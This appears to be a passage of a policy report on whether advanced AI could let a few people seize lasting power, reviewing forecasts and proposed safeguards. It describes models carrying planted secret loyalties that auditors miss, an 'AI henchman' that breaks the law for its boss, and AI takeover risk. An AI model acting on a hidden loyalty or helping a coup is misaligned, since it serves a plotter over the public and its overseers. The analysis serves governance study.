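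More than 60% of respondents said that nationalising a leading lab would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI, and 53% said the same of a conflict between the United States and China. More than 65% thought this ability would spread if someone openly released a major frontier model. Less obviously, 43% expected a binding international treaty to concentrate it. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents were thinking of nuclear treaties, which were meant to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small.

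None of this gives a probability that a few people will rule, because the number of actors building frontier AI doesn't determine who holds political power. Two or three companies could build all of it in 2035 while elections, courts and taxes continued, or dozens of actors could build it while one head of state used it to take over his own country. The survey is better evidence about the protections people are counting on. Only 5% of respondents expect regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI, and 68% expect productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors.

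### What AI researchers worry about

The best-known survey of AI researchers is the *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023 with 2,778 participants. One question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%.

That figure is now mainly of historical interest, since AI has changed enormously in three years. It also covers a different event. Rule by one human dictator might not count as disempowerment of the *species*, so a researcher who was sure that a president would use AI to rule forever could have answered 0% without contradicting themselves.

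The answers also depended on the wording. AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcome but specified that it happened because people couldn't control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, higher than for the general question, even though a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to be inconsistent. But the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and that mentioning a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

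In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities. They say the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hid how uncertain they were and how varied their concerns were. Their own survey, run in June and July 2024, asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries.

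| Main worry | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. That may be right, but people don't necessarily worry most about what they think is most likely. Someone could think there is a 20% chance that a few people will take power and still worry more about misinformation, because it is already happening.

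The categories also overlap. One answer under "malicious use" was about how armies and "profit-hungry corporations" would use AI, and one under "inequality" predicted billions for 0.001% of the population and ruin for millions of others. So more than 3.9% of researchers may worry most about something close to rule by a few. But even together, the answers about power concentration and inequality come to less than 8%.

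The sample has its own problems. The survey was only in English, and about one in thirteen of the people invited started it. The survey also predates most of the progress that has made superintelligence seem close.

The same is true of a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues prefer to the 2023 one. In that survey, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Anyone who still thinks so could accept nonplus's 23% and still consider the danger remote, because the first assumption is probably false on that view. But newer evidence weakens that view. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models now improve roughly twice as fast as before, mainly because AI does a growing share of the work.

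### Higher figures, lower figures and no figures

In the interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson gives perhaps a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion within five years. His estimate is about how soon very capable AI might arrive, not who would control it. But an intelligence explosion would make superintelligence this century very likely, and it could also give one country or company a lead that makes rule by a few easier.

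In a LessWrong post, one writer gave a 55–65% chance of "stable autocracy" or something equivalent within 20 years, one of the highest estimates for concentrated power. The writer defines this as ten or fewer entities controlling over 60% of the world's economic power in a way that ordinary democratic means can't reverse. Those entities could include states, or companies with millions of shareholders, so this is much broader than rule by fewer than 25 people.

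The writer built a simulation but chose the 60% threshold rather than deriving it. The post lists four developments that could prevent the outcome, with chances that add up to 50%. Unless some of them overlap, the chance of stable autocracy can be no more than 50%. LessWrong's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against AI-assisted writing. The post shows how high some people's estimates go, but it is little evidence that they are right.

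Other well-known estimates concern extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, has said that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments. In April 2024 he put the "existential threat" at more than 50%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes both figures and presents the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that human extinction is the expected result if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. People who hold this view have little reason to fear a lasting human dictatorship, because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, including any dictator.

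The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced much lower estimates. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-range questions about world events, gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among AI specialists was 3%.

The table leaves out estimates that cover only extinction, which would need a separate comparison.

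| Source | Event | Time limit | Assumptions | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century | Superintelligence and solved alignment | About 23% | Gut estimates and a simple model |
| The same, with invented chances of 80% and 60% | The same | The same | None | About 11% | Multiplication |
| Caplan | World totalitarian government that lasts at least 1,000 years | Begins within 1,000 years | None | 5% | Guess |
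| The LessWrong submission | Ten or fewer entities hold over 60% of economic power irreversibly | 20 years | None | 55–65% | Judgement and a simulation |
| 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of the species | None | None | 5% (median) | Researchers' judgement |

Averaging Caplan's 5% with the 11% would be a mistake. Caplan's figure covers only outcomes in which one government controls the whole world, and it allows far more time for such a government to appear.

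Many researchers don't give a probability. Kulveit and colleagues see a "substantial risk" that people will gradually lose their influence. Forethought's post calls AI-enabled coups a very serious risk, comparable in importance to AI takeover. Kornbluh quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warning of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover in the next six to twelve months.

Such phrases avoid false precision, but they can hide large disagreements. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had approved that wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. Readers could easily disagree as much about what "substantial risk" means, so a rough number with a wide range is usually more informative.

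### What the numbers are worth

Nearly all these estimates are personal judgements, and the ones about rule by a few people come from a small circle. Forethought published nonplus's article, Davidson's work on coups and much of MacAskill's work on lock-in. People who comment on each other's drafts tend to share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. People who think the danger is negligible rarely write long articles estimating it, so the published figures are probably too high on average.

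Nobody has a track record of predicting events like this, because none has happened, and skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI did it in July 2025. People who underestimated AI's progress may also have underestimated the dangers that depend on it, though one miss is weak evidence about a forecast for the whole century.

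The difference between 5% and 20% therefore deserves little weight. The ranking of heads of government above company leaders deserves more, because it rests on an argument that anyone can check. Governments can send armies into a data centre, while companies so far have no armies to send against a government. If armies came to run on AI that a company could secretly control, the ranking could change, even if nobody had updated the 23% figure.

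## What could keep control shared?

Some proposals for keeping control shared would make power harder to seize, others would spread the income from AI, and others would keep early decisions from becoming permanent. Most depend on companies or governments acting before anyone has superintelligence, because its owner could then refuse to comply.

### Making a coup harder

Forethought wants developers to prohibit models from helping with coups, both in the documents that set out how a model should behave and in their contracts with governments. Under these rules, a model that does AI research would refuse to give its successor a secret loyalty. Government AI would refuse to serve a party's interests, and no single person could command enough military AI to stage a coup.

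A plotter inside the company could get around these rules by using a copy of the model that lacks them or by tampering with the next model, so companies would need security that works even against their own chief executive. As an invented example, suppose five reviewers must approve every change to a model and each has a 10% chance of joining a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all five join is 1 in 100,000. But if AI that obeys the chief executive replaces the reviewers, he can change the model without anyone else's help. Forethought therefore wants separate human teams to control different stages of development even after AI can do all the work.

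A company could also take a digital fingerprint of a finished model and keep copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from all the numbers that make up the model, so changing any of those numbers would change it. A matching fingerprint would show that nobody had altered the model since, but not that the model was free of secret loyalties when the fingerprint was taken. To check for those, outside auditors would need the training data, the code and the full record of changes, since auditors who can only question a model don't detect the secret loyalties that researchers have planted.

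Models may also fail to detect a plot. Lobbying is legal, and a flaw in a computer system looks the same whether someone wants to repair it or exploit it. Forethought recommends that companies keep logs and look for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

Other people also need AI good enough to notice and resist a plot. Forethought would share each ability differently:

| Ability | Who should have access |
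|---|---|
| Weapons development | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing its use |
| Hacking | First the people who protect vital systems, then others |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Political and military strategy | Almost everyone, or at least all major parties and some foreign governments |

Legislators from every major party would also learn what the best models can do and who is using them. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one company's hidden loyalty or security flaw couldn't affect the whole army. Using several suppliers would help less if a small part of the army could seize power while the rest stood aside.

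Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It hopes to make removing them slow and conspicuous, for example with contracts that let both the company and the government veto dangerous uses. It also argues that today's leaders have good reason to agree to limits, since none of them knows who will be ahead when the technology arrives. Anyone who gains a clear lead will have much less reason to agree.

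### AI that refuses illegal orders

Soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order, partly because they could go to prison for obeying it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a similar limit into AI. AI agents would be loyal to the people they work for but would refuse to break the law for them. Governments could not put agents that lack this limit in certain powerful jobs.

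They call an agent without such limits an "AI henchman". It obeys the law only when breaking it would get its boss into trouble, and it has no fear of prison itself. In one example, a prison warden punishes a prisoner by withholding medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Today the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden tricked the staff into doing the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because an AI is not a "person" under the relevant law, the staff didn't know what they were doing, and some states are immune from such lawsuits.

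Scholars discussed the proposal's weaknesses at a meeting in Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that AI's legal skill is improving quickly. In 2022 the best AI earned no better than a B in law school exams, but by 2025 a newer model had earned several A+ grades. Deciding how strictly AI should apply the law may be harder. People often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Someone also has to decide whether the AI should follow a law's exact words or its purpose.

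These choices would matter most in a constitutional crisis. Suppose a president declares an emergency and postpones an election, the legislature calls this illegal, and the courts haven't yet ruled. If the army's AI acts on its best prediction of the ruling, the outcome may depend on who appointed the judges. If it does nothing until they rule, a small force loyal to the president may win in the meantime.

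Law-following AI would probably work best against a company executive or a general, whose coup would clearly be illegal. It would do less to stop an elected leader who first changed the law or filled the courts with allies, as leaders have done in many failing democracies. Forethought points out that some steps towards a coup, such as giving an AI a secret loyalty, may not be illegal, so developers would need to prohibit them separately.

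### Spreading income and ownership

Taxes are the most direct way to share income from AI, but they depend on a future government's goodwill. The Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids this by having an AI company promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The promise costs almost nothing when the company makes it, because such profits are unlikely.

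Suppose a company promises to share 20% of any profits above 1% of world output. World output is now roughly $115 trillion a year, so if the company's profits reached 5% of that, it would owe about $920 billion a year, or a little over $110 for each person on Earth. That would help the poorest people a great deal, but nobody could live on it in a rich country.

None of the leading AI companies appears to have signed such a clause. OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in and promised anything beyond that to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the limits when it restructured in 2025, long before it had anything like a windfall, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares instead. A company rich enough to owe $920 billion a year could probably also afford to fight the clause in court or lobby to change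 the law.

A public wealth fund would own shares in AI companies on everyone's behalf. Alaska has paid most of its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, which shows that a government can share income this way for decades. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to save money, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could.

People might be safer if they owned the shares themselves. In 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value each year for the benefit of all American adults. If people never sold the shares, they would own half of each company after about 27 years. Russia tried a quicker version in 1992, when it gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen owned much of the country's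 industry, partly through later deals with the government. A ban on selling would prevent some of this, but poor people may badly need the money from a sale.

Owning shares also doesn't necessarily bring control, because founders hold most of the votes at some companies, including Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. A government could insist on voting shares, but the officials who ran the fund would then gain power over the companies.

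*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that AI companies still need information from writers, researchers and ordinary users to train AI, but that these people usually have little power to negotiate. A company that can use the work of 1,000 publishers loses almost nothing by doing without one, so it has no reason to pay any of them much. If all 1,000 refuse together, it may have to pay them or accept limits on how it uses their work.

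The publishers would need an organisation to negotiate for them and a way to stop companies from getting the same text elsewhere without permission. They would also need governments to confirm that bargaining together doesn't break competition law. Vincent and colleagues think the companies' political influence would make ordinary regulation difficult. But bargaining works only while AI companies need new human work. If AI can learn from its own experiments, or from text written by other AI, the publishers will lose their leverage, much as workers lose theirs when AI can do their jobs.

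### Keeping decisions reversible

AGI could let people make commitments that last indefinitely. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), William MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth "belongs always to the living generation".

Intelsat, an international project to build the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States found it easier to join because the first agreements were temporary. A project to build AGI could also start with temporary agreements, since nobody yet knows how to govern such a project.

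The length of a temporary agreement matters more if AI speeds up technological progress. If a century of progress happened in a decade, a 19-year law would last through almost two centuries of change at today's pace. MacAskill suggests that laws could instead expire after AI has done a certain amount of computation. But an expiry date helps only if someone can enforce it. A ruler with a loyal army could ignore it. Even among honest partners, whoever had become strongest could demand better terms for renewal.

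People could postpone decisions about space. MacAskill suggests banning large claims beyond Earth, or requiring international approval for them. The rule could take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A treaty about something else could include a clause that allows travel beyond the solar system only under an international agreement. Such a clause might meet little resistance now because few officials think anyone will travel that far soon. But the United States currently has a very permissive policy on private use of space resources, and it might be able to ignore a treaty if it had nearly all the world's rockets.

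Governments could also slow the intelligence explosion, for example by limiting the number of new chips or power stations each year. MacAskill argues that leaders in Washington and Beijing would probably want this, since an economy that doubles every six months would threaten their positions. Sharing might also appeal to them, because a certain 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of all of it.

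Each side would still worry that the other might cheat. Suppose each country gets 3 for a year in which both go slowly and 1 for a year in which both race. A country that races while the other goes slowly gets 5 that year, but both race from then on. If the contest has a 90% chance of continuing each year, going slowly is worth 30 in total and cheating is worth 14. If the chance is 30%, going slowly is worth 4.3 and cheating is worth 5.4. Agreements therefore work best when no one can win quickly. This is a serious problem for agreements to slow AI, because a few months of secret progress might decide the contest.

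### Not building superintelligence yet

The simplest way to prevent a few people from controlling superintelligence is not to build it until someone has found a safe way to govern it. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Anthony Aguirre argues that no existing institution could develop controllable AGI without inviting an attack, because rivals would see the AGI as a threat whether or not its owner could control it. He considers it even worse to release very powerful AI to everyone and hope for the best. In *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report on Team Human, a public campaign that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

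To enforce a halt, governments would have to limit how much computing power anyone uses to train AI, and keep track of the chips. This may be possible today, because a few companies own most of the chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Enforcement would get harder as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model fell by two thirds each year, a $1 billion project would cost about $4 million after five years. Inspectors would then have to look for small clusters of chips as well as large data centres.

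A halt only to superintelligence would prevent less concentration of power than it seems to. AI that matched the best human experts could still replace most workers and soldiers, and Forethought's coup scenarios involve AI only a little more capable than that. Even in *AI 2040*, the plan that delays superintelligence by a decade, few Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. Someone would also have to decide when to lift the halt. An agency that could inspect every data centre in the world and choose who builds superintelligence first would need strong checks. Even so, a halt has a large advantage over most other remedies, since people would still have courts, elections and jobs while they worked out what to do next.

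### What governments and companies had done by December 2026

The main American response so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that also checks them, and an independent board committee that oversees everyone else.

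The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

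The accord covers safety risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that break into other systems, but it doesn't mention a chief executive or president who misuses a perfectly obedient model. Auditors could help prevent this if they also searched models for secret loyalties and reported to legislators. Under the accord, they report to the company's own board, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the directors.

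In September, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A broader treaty looked unlikely, since that same week Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

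The agreement to keep people involved in military decisions could help keep power shared, depending on how many people it involves. If thousands of officers must approve the use of force, some of them can refuse an illegal order. Having one president approve everything would still keep a person involved, but no one else could refuse.

On 12 November four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The groups cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They claim that practices including developing superintelligence and letting AI improve itself violate California's unfair competition law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier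 AI* (2026). No court had ruled by mid-November. The plaintiffs mainly want to prevent catastrophes, and the full title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) also mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks. If they won, they would also stop five powerful companies from gaining more power through new models, but Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer could carry on.

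Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September. According to THE Journal, the code requires the models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than break the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The code ranks human control above everything else the models do, which should make an AI takeover less likely. But it doesn't settle which humans should have that control, and someone plotting to seize power would also want an AI that always obeys its operators.

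| Measure | Status | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Safety |
| US–China understanding on military AI | No published details | Safety, and concentration if many people must approve |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | No ruling | Mainly safety; a win would also limit five companies |
| Microsoft's draft code | Not yet used in training | Safety |

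Laws may follow. Democrats won control of Congress in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI, as Swenson reports.

### One developer or many?

Measures that make AI safer can also leave fewer people in control of it. A single developer has no competitors, so it can take more time over safety. Governments can watch one project more easily than a hundred, and thieves have fewer places to steal from. But one project could end up with far better AI than anyone else. Forethought warns that nobody outside would know enough to audit the project, and that its own AI auditors might share the secret loyalty they were supposed to find. If AI spreads widely, nobody gains such a lead, but more people can build weapons with it or lose control of it.

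As a made-up example, suppose that each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and that the chance of someone seizing power falls as the number of developers rises.

| Developers | Someone seizes power | Someone causes a catastrophe | At least one of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1% | 41% |
| 3 | 10% | 3% | 13% |
| 10 | 3% | 10% | 12% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 64% |

With these numbers, the safest number of developers is between three and ten. If better safeguards cut each developer's chance of a catastrophe to 0.1%, the total risk would be about 10% with three developers and 4% with ten. Safety research therefore makes sharing power less dangerous. The example leaves out racing, which would probably make each developer more careless as the number of rivals grew.

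Competition law already discourages AI companies from coordinating, because an agreement between rivals to be careful can look a lot like a cartel. An antitrust lawsuit claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying customers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A government could exempt safety agreements, but it would then have to make sure that the companies didn't use them to keep out newcomers.

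Some proposals try to combine the advantages of both. Forethought suggests that if governments insist on one project, several organisations should sell access to its models, and courts, legislators and allied countries should oversee the project. MacAskill prefers a group of democracies that balance one another, or one leading country in which several companies share power. He also suggests that American allies build more data centres and chip factories so they have something to bargain with. These arrangements are more complicated than either extreme, and they depend on partners continuing to watch each other even when one is pulling ahead.

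### How remedies could backfire

People who try to stop power from becoming concentrated may end up holding it themselves. A president who takes over an AI company to stop its chief executive from becoming too powerful would then control both the company's AI and the army. A country that races ahead in AI to keep autocracies from dominating the world may become able to dominate it instead.

Hadshar adds that talking about the danger could make it worse. Detailed accounts of how to seize power might prompt someone to try. If every leader believed the others were planning to take over, some might try to do so first, even if they would have preferred to share power. Hadshar therefore recommends less hostile language and thinks most people should only keep the danger in mind for now. This caution has a drawback, because voters can't demand protection from a danger they have never heard of.

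She also favours measures that are hard for an ambitious person to misuse, such as audits and transparency. Auditors who report to legislators from every party help many people notice a plot without giving any of them command of the AI. An official who alone can refuse or withdraw licences can favour loyal companies and punish the rest. Courts and fixed rules could limit this, but leaders often demand exceptions in an emergency.
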